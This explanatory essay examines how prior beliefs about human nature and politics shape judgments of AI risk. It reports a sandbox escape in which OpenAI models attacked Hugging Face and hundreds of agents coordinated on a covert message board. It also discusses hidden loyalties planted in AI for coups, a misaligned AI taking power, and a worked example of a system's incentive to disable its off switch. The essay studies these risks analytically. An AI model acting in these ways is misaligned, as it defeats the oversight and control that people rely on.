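# How beliefs about human nature and international politics shape judgments of AI risk

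## What does it mean for a prior belief to shape a view of AI risk?

People who accept the same facts about artificial intelligence (AI) can still disagree enormously about how dangerous it is. Some of the disagreement is technical, about what the systems can do and how well engineers can control them. Some of it depends on questions that long predate AI, such as whether people abuse power once they have it, or whether rival governments keep their agreements. Most adults have rough answers to these questions long before they read anything about AI. A worldview is a set of such general beliefs about how people, states or history work. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence, and many of the priors people bring to AI come from their worldviews.

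### One incident, two readings

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet connection. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) described how they broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible.

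In the Indian Express article *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called a data breach involving an OpenAI-linked agent a "wake-up call". He expected more such incidents if AI development stays on its present path, and wanted urgent action to prevent them. In the Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, John Thickstun, an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell University, considered the disclosure of the breach mostly publicity. He said OpenAI has stressed the danger of its products since 2019 because danger implies power, and power attracts investment and favourable regulation. He saw no reason to think computer systems would become less secure as long as attackers and defenders have comparable AI tools, and if anything expected them to become more secure.

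Neither man disputes that the models got in, and more facts did not resolve the disagreement between the two readings. In September, CBS News reported in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* that outside investigators had found about 1,200 AI agents using a covert message board, 700 of which joined the attack. The head of one AI safety company told CBS that the hack was clear evidence that nobody yet knows how to build such systems safely. A month later, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) concluded from the later reporting, in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that people who were alarmed had believed the industry's own story about its power.

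### Bayes' rule

Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century British cleric, left behind an essay with a theorem for combining a prior with new evidence. Of the several versions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), the one in odds is the easiest to work by hand. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

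odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)]

Take the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A sceptic gives it 0.1% and a worried reader gives it 25%. Both now read about an incident, and both think such an incident five times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. (All these numbers are invented for illustration.)

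The sceptic starts at odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 5 to 999, a probability of 5/1004, or about 0.5%. The worried reader starts at odds of 1 to 3 and moves to 5 to 3, a probability of 5/8, or 62.5%.

The sceptic, who has moved by less than half a percentage point, will seem stubborn to the worried reader, who will seem to the sceptic to have panicked by jumping 37.5 points. Yet both multiplied their odds by the same factor, so the worried reader's odds are still 333 times the sceptic's, as they were before the report. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends thinking in logarithms of odds because equally strong evidence then produces equal steps, wherever a person starts.

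Evidence of this kind can eventually persuade the sceptic, but it takes a lot. Four independent incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 38%, and a fifth would raise it to about 76%. The incidents have to be independent because five newspaper stories about one hack are close to a single piece of evidence.

### Four things to disagree about

The two readers in the example differ only in their priors, but people in real disputes usually differ in other ways too, and it helps to know what those are.

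They may assign the evidence different likelihood ratios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people with very different priors can agree on how strongly a claim predicts some result if they know, for example, how often such results occur when the claim is true. Scientists design experiments to secure that agreement. Nobody can do so for sandbox escapes, because nobody has a sample of civilisations that AI destroyed and another of civilisations that it did not. A reader has to estimate the ratio, and general beliefs about people affect that estimate too. Thickstun's suspicion of OpenAI works this way. If a company would publish an alarming account whether or not its technology was a grave danger, the alarm in the account is weak evidence of grave danger, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. With a ratio of 1.2, again an invented figure, even the worried reader would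 go only from 25% to about 29%.

A reader can discount a report on technical grounds as well. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would normally be running, so the test gave something like an upper bound on the danger. He also thought the company's report read like marketing. He still concluded that the incident should be a wake-up call, because he expects such safeguards to sometimes fail.

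People may also hold different causal models, or accounts of what causes what. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, answered Bengio that software has no purposes apart from those its developers' choices give it. On her account, which The Indian Express also reported, deceptive behaviour in a test is evidence about the developer's precautions. The remedies that follow are testing obligations, incident reporting and liability. People who think the problem lies in the model's own goals look first to technical research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Dignum and Bengio could agree on the probability of another such hack and still spend money on different remedies.

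The dispute over open models is of the same kind. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that dozens of companies led by Nvidia responded to the hack by forming an alliance to build open-source defensive tools. Days earlier, many of them had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban models that anyone can download. Safety advocates drew the opposite lesson from the hack, because users can sometimes strip the safeguards from such models. The companies have a commercial stake, but whether openness helps attackers or defenders more is also a real causal question. Marcus reported that Hugging Face itself used open models from China to contain the attack.

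Last, people may value different things. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifesto-style texts, one from each camp. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, puts survival before everything else. The investor Marc Andreessen puts growth and abundance first and treats regulation as an obstacle to both. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which is concerned with present harm to marginalised communities, puts justice first and defends a right to refuse harmful technology. One text per camp is a small sample, as they acknowledge, but it is enough to show why agreement on probabilities would not end the argument. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 1% can still disagree about whether to delay, for ten years, a system that might cure diseases.

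### Accident, misuse and structure

"AI risk" covers several different dangers, and a belief about people or states may strongly affect how someone judges one of them but hardly affect how they judge another. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found that most analysts used two categories. Misuse risk is harm from people who deliberately use AI to do damage or seize power. Accident risk is harm from AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Accident risk includes misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend.

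Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that the categories of accident and misuse consider only the person or machine that directly caused the harm. They added structural risk, which is harm that nobody intends and that arises from the situation AI creates between actors, such as a race. Their historical example is the railway system of 1914. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise and helped cause a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. An AI counterpart would be a system that tracks missiles and submarines so well that a country doubts its nuclear forces could survive a first strike. In a crisis, even a defensively minded government might then feel pressure to strike first, and the resulting war need not involve any AI weapons.

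What looks like a plain accident can also have a structural cause. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed the vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because a car that braked too readily would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they feared that the new chief executive would close their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose testing for a structural cause by imagining one person behaving better. The problem lies with that person if the danger would drop sharply, and in the structure if it would stay about the same because others face the same pressures.

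Some cases don't fit neatly into these categories. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant pointed to catastrophes that nobody intends but that someone negligently allows, which are neither misuse nor quite accident. Another, Rohin Shah, replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes while calling them accidents, and that "structural" sounds more as if no one was at fault. Dignum has the same worry about the Hugging Face hack. She argued that a company that presents such an incident as an unavoidable by-product of a race makes its own business decision look inevitable. So the choice of category is partly a judgment about blame, and people's worldviews affect it.

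### Where the causes of conflict lie

Scholars of war are similarly divided into three groups. In 1951 Kenneth Waltz, then a graduate student, was reading the literature on power in international politics and could not understand why authors on the same subject contradicted each other. He developed his answer in *Man, the State and War* (1959). Some writers look for the causes of war in human nature and behaviour, some in the internal make-up of states, and some in the system of states, which has no government above it. Waltz called these views "images" because the word suggests a picture in the mind, and because anyone who explains international events has to leave some things out in order to see others.

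Waltz himself gave most weight to the international system. He argued that states balance against one another because they have no common authority over them, even if none of them is malevolent. Without such an authority, they could stay reliably at peace only if every state were perfect and remained so. *Understanding Man, the State, and War* (2009) finds conceptual and logical errors in his reasoning and traces them partly to the difficulty of fitting the three images together. The division into three images is useful even to people who reject his conclusion.

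Different beliefs matter for different AI dangers. Estimates of the risk of misuse depend heavily on beliefs about human nature, specifically how many people would do great harm if they had the means and how far power corrupts those who already hold it. The economist Thomas Sowell draws a contrast directly relevant to these questions, between a "constrained" vision, in which human nature is fixed and limited, and an "unconstrained" one, in which it can greatly improve. A state's political institutions also matter, because a leader who controls powerful AI is more dangerous where no court or legislature can stop him.

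Structural risk depends more on the system of states. Within a country, a regulator can force every firm to keep safety measures in place. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that no such authority exists over countries. They quote the American defence official Bob Work, who said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Realists, who hold that states must compete for security or power because no authority stands above them, will expect many governments to reason like Work and few to hold back for long.

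Accident risk, which includes misalignment, is the most technical of the three. A person's view of human nature is little help in judging whether an engineer can make a neural network reliable, but it does affect how much care that person expects the engineer's employer to take, as the Uber case illustrates.

"Optimist" and "pessimist" are poor labels. Someone can think well of most people and still expect decent governments to race each other into disaster. Someone else can distrust human nature, fear misuse above all, and therefore want their own country to get the technology first.

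### What a prior is not

Even a fair-minded person needs a prior, because Bayes' rule gives no answer without one. A prior can be simple knowledge about a population rather than a prejudice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of a drug test that correctly identifies 95% of heroin users and 90% of non-users. Joe is picked at random from a population in which 3% use heroin, so the prior probability that he is a user is 3%. If he tests positive, that probability rises to only about 23%, because non-users are so numerous that their false positives outnumber the true positives. Many people would make the well-known mistake of ignoring the prior and concluding that he is almost certainly a user.

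A prior belief can itself rest on evidence. A historian's prior about arms races may draw on thirty years of reading, and it is called "prior" only because the historian held it before reading the next report.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a dispute among philosophers over which priors are acceptable. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that is coherent, meaning roughly that the person's probabilities fit together. Objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, which they take to mean, at a minimum, spreading belief evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. This rule is controversial because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. For AI, an even spread over "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gives catastrophe a probability of 50%, while an even spread over catastrophe, stagnation, modest benefit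 and great benefit gives it 25%. A prior can still be careless or wishful, and no evidence can change a prior of exactly zero, but a critic has to show the fault in the particular case.

Showing where a belief came from is not enough to refute it. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with very little human involvement. US senator Chris Murphy responded that AI "is going to destroy us" unless the government regulates it, Common Dreams reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied by accusing companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare politicians into rules that would hurt open models (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*). If the studies are unsound, that is a reason to doubt their findings. But even if LeCun is right about Anthropic's motive,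 that only explains why the company would want to publish, and the attack could still have happened exactly as described.

The origin of a belief still matters, because it affects whether a person's holding the belief is evidence that it is true. Suppose a woman grew up in a military family and believes that rival states always cheat on arms agreements. If her upbringing would have given her that belief whether or not it was true, then her believing it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way. An opponent who points this out gives a good reason not to take her word for it, but he does not show that rivals keep their agreements, which would require the record of the agreements themselves. The same applies to his own confidence in treaties if he picked it up from parents who were diplomats.

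## How do beliefs about human nature affect trust in people who control AI?

A small number of companies and governments control the most capable AI systems. How far anyone should trust them depends partly on what people tend to do with power. Thomas Sowell's *A Conflict of Visions* (1987), the best-known attempt to trace political disputes to beliefs about human nature, introduced the contrast between constrained and unconstrained visions. Sowell wrote about economics, law and war, but the investor Marc Andreessen has since applied his terms to AI.

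### Sowell's two visions

Sowell uses "vision" to mean something less developed than a theory, on which people build their theories. The economist Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib, quotes him describing it as more like a "hunch" than an exercise in logic. People with the constrained vision expect selfishness and ignorance to last, and ask which arrangements will get tolerable behaviour out of people as they are. Those with the unconstrained vision expect people to improve and blame bad institutions for much of what people do wrong. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Blank Slate* (2002), renamed the two visions tragic and utopian, though few people would call their own vision utopian.

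In *Unconstrained Ideology*, a hostile review of the book, Kupers lists Thomas Hobbes, Adam Smith and Edmund Burke among the constrained thinkers, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau and William Godwin among the unconstrained. Thinkers on the same side reached very different political conclusions. Hobbes thought that people without a ruler would live in constant fear of one another, and concluded that they need a sovereign with almost unlimited power. Smith also took self-interest for granted, but he thought that market competition could turn much of it to public benefit. Rousseau thought that people were not naturally enemies and that society had corrupted them. Godwin, an English philosopher of the 1790s, trusted individual reason so much that he hoped to do without government. In a passage that Kling quotes in a 2009 Econlib post, Sowell remarks that Godwin's arguments could support socialism if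 faith in reason were slightly weaker or selfishness slightly more stubborn.

The visions also differ over knowledge. People with the constrained vision think that no individual knows enough to run a society, because most useful knowledge is scattered in prices, habits and traditions that have survived generations of trial and error. Godwin, however, thought experience was overrated compared with a cultivated mind. Kling thinks the contrast is better framed as whether more wisdom lies in inherited culture or in an enlightened elite. With the contrast framed this way, a reader can believe that the head of an AI company is honest and public-spirited, and still doubt that he or anyone else knows enough to steer a society through the changes his product will bring.

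### From corruptible people to coups

The belief that people are self-interested and that power corrupts them does not by itself support any conclusion about AI, because selfish people have always existed and most of them have never ruled anything. Such a conclusion also requires a premise about what AI changes.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, supply one. Their argument runs roughly like this:

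1. Some people in high positions would seize power illegally if they expected to succeed.
2. At present they need soldiers to obey them and officials to run the country, and those people can refuse.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials.
4. A small group that controls such AI would therefore no longer need many people's consent.

They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a few officials could keep sole access to an AI that is better than any human at strategy, persuasion and hacking.

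In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Davidson said that military coups have historically been common "when people can get away with it". He also argued that industrialisation helped democracy because countries gained an advantage from having educated and free populations. AI could reverse this by making citizens unimportant to a country's competitiveness.

A critic could argue that institutions contain ambition well, since coups have been rare in rich, long-established democracies. Davidson and his colleagues can accept this, because they claim that the institutions work by depending on many people and that AI would remove that dependence. The disagreement is then about the third and fourth steps, which a low opinion of human nature does not help settle.

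The fourth step also assumes that the AI obeys. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily use people to supervise it. This would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. If so, someone who believes that people are ambitious for power should consider this kind of accident more likely, as well as misuse. The commenter added that if the AI instead handed power to the plotters, this would be some evidence that alignment was working.

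Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to set and enforce rules against such uses, auditors to look for hidden loyalties, several parties to share access to the most advanced systems, and governments to oversee the developers more closely. These remedies fit the constrained vision because they rely on outside checks instead of the virtue of whoever is in charge. But the people who run those checks are as corruptible as anyone else.

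### From corruptible people to distrust of regulators

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) starts from the same low opinion of people. He says he and his allies hold Sowell's constrained vision, and he lists the unconstrained vision among their enemies. Fortune (2023) described the manifesto as a defence of libertarian capitalism and a tirade against collectivism, institutions and risk management.

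Andreessen argues that markets don't depend on good intentions. He quotes Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. He takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek the argument that buyers and sellers hold the information needed to run an economy, and that no central planner can collect it. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, while the rest goes to society. On this account, nobody needs to trust the people who run AI companies, because they can get rich only by making everyone else much richer.

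Andreessen makes no such allowance for regulators. His list of enemies includes regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it, and experts who never suffer the consequences of their mistakes. He then argues for developing AI quickly because it could prevent many deaths, from diseases to car crashes. He calls deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been delayed "a form of murder".

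To distrust the regulator more than the company, Andreessen needs the premise that customers and competitors discipline companies better than courts, legislatures and voters discipline officials. To argue from there for developing AI quickly, he also needs the premise that AI's own dangers are small or reversible enough for the lives it saves to outweigh them. The second premise is not about human nature, and the first is partly about it but mainly about institutions. The Nordhaus estimate supports the first premise less than Andreessen suggests, because it covers the value of innovations that companies sell, but not harm to people who never bought the product or what a company might do with a system it kept for itself.

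Kupers attacked the first claim decades before the manifesto was written. He found it curious that people with the constrained vision could worry so much about malevolence at the tax authority and not at all about malevolence at Exxon. He blamed their definition of power, which in Sowell's account covers only the ability to reduce someone's existing options. By this definition, an employer who offers a starving man subsistence wages exercises no power over him, because the offer takes away none of his options. Kupers thought anyone who had considered a town with a single employer would find this implausible.

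Suppose most businesses in a country came to depend on one AI company's models. Under the narrow definition of power, the company has no power over these customers as long as it doesn't interfere with the options they had before. Anyone who finds that absurd but shares Andreessen's view of human nature will conclude that power corrupts AI executives as well as regulators.

It is also debatable how constrained Andreessen's vision is. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism* accepts that he does not believe in human perfectibility and that he properly invokes Sowell and Hayek on the limits of central control. It also notes that he rejects any trade-off between energy and the environment because he considers nuclear power the obvious answer. But Sowell regarded thinking in trade-offs rather than solutions as a hallmark of the constrained vision. Andreessen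 believes that more technology can solve any material problem, which The American Mind's *The False Promise of the Techno-Optimist* treats as his whole argument. He seems to combine a constrained view of people with a nearly unconstrained view of technology.

Kupers's criticism of Sowell could explain this case. He thinks Sowell wrongly combined Burke's conservatism, which defends inherited practice, with Smith's, which defends the market. As free markets spread through Europe and the United States, they destroyed much inherited practice. Followers of Burke and Smith both have the constrained vision, but a follower of Burke will see AI as a wholesale change to arrangements that took centuries to develop and will want to slow it down, while a follower of Smith will see the market producing something people want.

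### From corruptible people to AI for everyone

People who believe that power corrupts can also conclude that nobody should have a monopoly on powerful AI, and that as many people as possible should therefore have it. That second conclusion assumes that the many holders could stop one another from abusing it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation that might control a very powerful AI has a 10% chance of trying to abuse it to seize power. If only one organisation has the AI, the chance of an attempt is 10%, and nobody can resist. If ten have it and decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Spreading the AI still makes everyone safer if the other nine can reliably defeat an attacker. If attackers almost always win, spreading it makes a successful seizure of power about six times as likely.

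The dispute over open models after the Hugging Face hack was largely about this premise. People can disagree about it even if they agree on how many villains there are. Davidson and his co-authors take one intermediate position. They would have several parties share the most advanced systems, which is much more restrictive than letting anyone download them.

### From decent people to three different forecasts

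The opposite starting point, that people are mostly decent and institutions learn from their mistakes, leaves just as much open.

The belief that institutions learn from their mistakes can make people calmer about AI. For example, investigators' findings about the fatal Uber self-driving crash gave other developers a chance to learn from it. Someone who expects AI to follow this pattern will expect some accidents and then better rules. This also assumes that the accidents come early enough, and are small enough, for institutions to survive and learn from them.

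It can also lead to support for strong expert control. In another 2009 Econlib post, Kling quotes the behavioural economist Richard Thaler's reply to the complaint that bureaucrats make errors too. Thaler asked whether people wouldn't rather have a qualified technician inspect an aircraft's engines than do it themselves. Kling replied that experts don't have nearly enough knowledge to dictate to everyone else. Thaler is surely right about aircraft engines, because engineers have studied decades of failures and know what a dangerous engine looks like. His argument applies to AI only if qualified inspectors exist, or soon will, and know what a dangerous model looks like. Someone could doubt this even with great faith in the inspectors' good intentions.

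The third conclusion is that AI will lead to disaster. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares forecast that building AI much smarter than people would kill everyone. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the book's website, they call themselves more optimistic than many people about human nature and say human goodness could deepen with time. They expect that they worry less than most people about nuclear war and worst-case climate change, and they mostly do not fear a dystopian future if humanity survives AI.

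They argue that AI will lead to disaster. Researchers are trying to build AI far smarter than any human and will probably succeed at some point. Current methods give people very little ability to choose what sort of future such an AI would steer towards, and most possible futures are bad for humans. None of these steps requires anyone to be greedy or cruel, so on this argument everyone would die even if all the builders had good intentions. Whether the argument is right depends on the engineering and on whether human motives are any guide to a machine's, which is a separate question.

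These two authors' descriptions of their own temperament are weak evidence, since they have an interest in denying that gloom explains their conclusion. But anyone can check that their argument contains no hidden premise about human wickedness. Their good opinion of people does appear in their discussion of the remedy, where they say they think humanity is able to halt the development of such AI. A reader who accepted their technical premises but shared Hobbes's view of people would think the machine just as dangerous and might see little hope of a voluntary halt.

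### Critics of the two visions

All of this assumes that Sowell's two visions describe real differences between people, and several critics doubt it. The economist Bryan Caplan asked why Sowell did not just classify people by where they stand between laissez-faire and government control, since supporters of either policy have a wide range of underlying assumptions. If he is right, a person's position on AI regulation reveals little about their view of human nature. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, supports him on one point by placing libertarians in both camps. It says that followers of Hayek and Milton Friedman see a world of scarcity and conflict, while followers of Ayn Rand and Robert Nozick see one of harmony and cooperation.

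Kling defended Sowell by arguing that people's underlying assumptions show when a market produces a result they dislike. Those who supported the market because it happened to work will then want experts to repair it, while those who think experts are no wiser than anyone else will leave it alone. This is a good answer, and it leads to a prediction about AI. Two people might oppose a licensing law for AI models, one because AI seems harmless and the other because regulators never know enough. They will vote the same way today, but after a serious accident the first will probably change sides and the second may not. Kling does concede Caplan's main observation, however, because his defence works only if people with different visions can support the same policy.

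Caplan also found a paradox in the appeal to tradition. If a society has always believed in the unconstrained vision, someone with the constrained vision cannot appeal to tradition to change that society. A reader of Kling's post objected that Sowell was describing real societies, not imaginary ones. Kupers raises a similar difficulty that is harder to dismiss. He argues that people with the constrained vision say institutions survive because they work, and then cite their survival as evidence that they work. Some group also has to decide what tradition requires in a new case, and this group becomes the elite that the constrained vision was supposed to avoid.

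No society has inherited customs for handling machines that can do most of its work, so someone who wants to rely on accumulated experience first has to decide whether AI resembles a drug, a weapon, a printing press or an employee. Each has its own tradition of control. Choosing among them takes the kind of explicit reasoning that people with the constrained vision distrust.

Kupers also called the unconstrained vision a "straw vision" because Sowell built rule by a gifted few into it. Many people who think well of human nature think well of ordinary citizens in particular, and Sowell's scheme has no obvious place for them. They might want a public vote or a citizens' assembly to decide how fast AI develops, and would trust neither the companies nor a board of experts to decide for them.

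The American Conservative's *Impaired Visions*, by Jordan Michael Smith, tests Sowell's distinction between constrained and unconstrained visions on foreign policy. Sowell had written that people with the unconstrained vision seek peace through negotiation and restraint in armaments, while those with the constrained vision seek it through military strength and deterrence. Smith thought very few conservatives held the constrained vision in foreign policy. He could hardly imagine a more unconstrained policy than invading Iraq to implant liberal democracy there quickly, yet most Republicans supported it. So did Sowell, who wrote in 2002 that caution is sometimes the most dangerous policy. By 2006 Sowell was criticising nation-building, arguing that people are not building blocks. Smith concluded that most political debates do not depend on beliefs about human nature. For example, he attributed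 conservative opposition to government health care to beliefs about individual responsibility and the proper role of government.

Sowell partly answers this in his book, where he writes that some visions are inconsistent or hybrid, so nobody can simply equate the two visions with left and right. One of Kling's readers went further, suggesting that the same person often has different visions on different issues, such as a constrained vision of health-care reform and an unconstrained vision of the Iraq war.

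That is probably true, but it makes the visions much less useful for prediction. If people change visions from one issue to another, their opinions on taxes or policing are a poor guide to whether they trust the head of an AI company. It would be better to ask them about AI companies directly.

### How much a view of human nature decides

In simplified form, the chance that somebody uses AI to seize power is the product of two probabilities:

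P(seizure) = P(someone tries) × P(success, given an attempt)

A person's view of human nature mainly affects the first probability, that someone will make an attempt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cynic puts this at 80% and someone with more faith in people puts it at 20%. If they agree about the second probability, that an attempt will succeed, the cynic's estimate of the danger will be four times as high. But if the cynic thinks existing safeguards would defeat 99 attempts in 100, while the other expects half of all attempts to succeed, the cynic's estimate is 0.8% and the other's is 10%.

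The second probability also depends on beliefs about human nature. An attempt can fail because an engineer reports a hidden loyalty or an officer disobeys an order, and someone who thinks well of people will expect such resistance more often. But they have less reason to expect it if they also believe that AI will soon replace the engineer and the officer.

So a view of human nature rules out some arguments about AI risk but does not determine a conclusion about it. Someone who thinks power corrupts nearly everyone cannot consistently feel safe just because the right company is ahead. To feel safe, they have to identify a check on that company that would work even if its leaders were corrupt. Someone who thinks people are mostly decent cannot treat abuse as inevitable. If they expect a catastrophe, they have to attribute it to ignorance, technical failure, a few exceptional villains, or a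 situation that pushes decent people into doing harm. Behavioural research on cooperation and power can help show which view of people is closer to the truth, but not whether an audit would catch a hidden loyalty or whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

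## Do beliefs about human motives apply to machines?

People have thousands of years of experience of what other people do with power, but very little of what a highly capable machine would do with it. Several critics think people fear an AI takeover because they have watched clever, ambitious humans seize power and expect a clever machine to try it too. This is a charge of projection, or unconsciously attributing one's own traits to somebody else. If the critics are right, a low opinion of human nature is a reason to fear the people who control AI, but not the AI itself.

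### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Steven Pinker considers it a fallacy that intelligence implies a will to power. In a passage reposted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says the two traits "just happened to come bundled" in Homo sapiens.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made the same case at greater length in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, without specifying the goal. Animals got their goals from natural selection. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain social dominance and reproduce, so people now find it hard to imagine intelligence without a drive for dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection and never needed a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun conclude that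 a machine's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

Zador and LeCun support this with the example of Asian elephants, another intelligent animal. The females live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight one another for mates. Females are presumably no less intelligent than males, so something other than intelligence must explain the fighting, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. This is good evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, but it doesn't show whether engineers can give a machine the goals they intend.

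The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the charge more personal in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). His essay begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI whose only task is picking strawberries and which becomes a danger to civilisation (opening reprinted in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses*, 2022). Chiang thought Musk was describing how technology companies already behave. He concluded that Silicon Valley capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization*, 2017).

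Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance doesn't show an idea is false. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but that doesn't make fusion power impossible. Chiang's comparison of superintelligent AI to corporations may even support the people he criticises. A corporation is not a primate and has no hormones, so if corporations pursue growth at everyone else's expense, the targets and competition they face must explain much of it. A machine could face those too. Chiang could answer that corporations are made up of people, whose motives as primates could still explain the behaviour.

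### Fear of the outsider

After recording conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a different psychological explanation in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, on Overcoming Bias. He suggested that the best single explanation of their differences was how far each person treated AI as an outsider. People partial to their own race or nation tend to think worse of other groups' motives and to believe more strongly in an essence their own group shares. Hanson thinks many people favor humans over AI in the same way.

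He asks why anyone should fear AI more than their own descendants. Even without AI, future generations will be richer and more capable than people alive today, hold different values, and take over positions of power, perhaps violently. People accept this fairly calmly, yet they demand much tighter control over AI than over most humans and organisations.

Hanson's evidence is that people who side strongly with humans also tend to expect AIs to be more selfish, more deceptive and better at plotting together, and to give less moral weight to AI experiences. He thinks these correlations would be puzzling unless partiality were driving them. But they would also appear if some people had sided with humanity because they had concluded on technical grounds that AI will have alien goals, and Hanson accepts that causation can run both ways. A reader of the post suggested that the two sides are talking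 about different things. Hanson assumes that AIs will have values of their own, while many of the people he talked to may expect a mindless process that optimises something, and it isn't prejudice to think that such a process has no values.

Hanson's diagnosis also conflicts with Pinker's. Pinker thinks frightened people imagine a machine too much like a human, while Hanson thinks they imagine one too unlike a human. Some people may make one mistake and some the other, but if critics can explain the same fear in opposite ways, it is better to examine the argument for the fear than the people who make that argument.

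Hanson is calmer about AI risk partly because he thinks law and competition, rather than goodwill, keep the peace among humans, firms and nations. If he is right, the same incentives might keep the peace with AIs. Someone who thinks peace depends on human kindness has more reason to fear a machine that lacks it.

### Instrumental convergence

The main reply to the charge of projection is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a capable system reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea, which doesn't depend on a drive to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch coffee once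 it is off.

The argument that such a system would be dangerous has roughly these premises:

1. The system chooses its actions by predicting how well they will serve some goal.
2. For most goals, it will do better if it keeps running and gains money, computing power, information or access.
3. It is capable enough to work this out and to get those things.
4. Nothing in its goals or training counts heavily enough against getting them in ways that people would forbid.
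5. People and other AI systems can't stop it in time.

Carlsmith (2021) writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have incentives to seek power over them if the agents' objectives were problematic.

An example with invented numbers shows how a system could have an incentive to disable its off switch. Suppose it scores 1 point only if it finishes a task. It has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running, but a 20% chance of being switched off first, so its expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Disabling the switch raises that to 0.9. The gain of 0.18 comes entirely from the task, because the system gets no points for staying on. Its designers can remove the incentive by deducting more than 0.18 points for touching the switch. But if they deduct points only when they catch it, and the system expects to be caught 25% of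 the time, the deduction has to be four times as large, or more than 0.72.

The evolutionary argument does not affect this calculation, because the system in the example has no survival instinct. Zador and LeCun's other claim, that AI will serve whatever goals people set, does affect it, because it contradicts the fourth premise. They mention Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. Such a rule would work like a very large deduction if designers could make the system follow it in situations they had not foreseen. AI experts disagree about whether designers choose a system's goals or the goals emerge in training.

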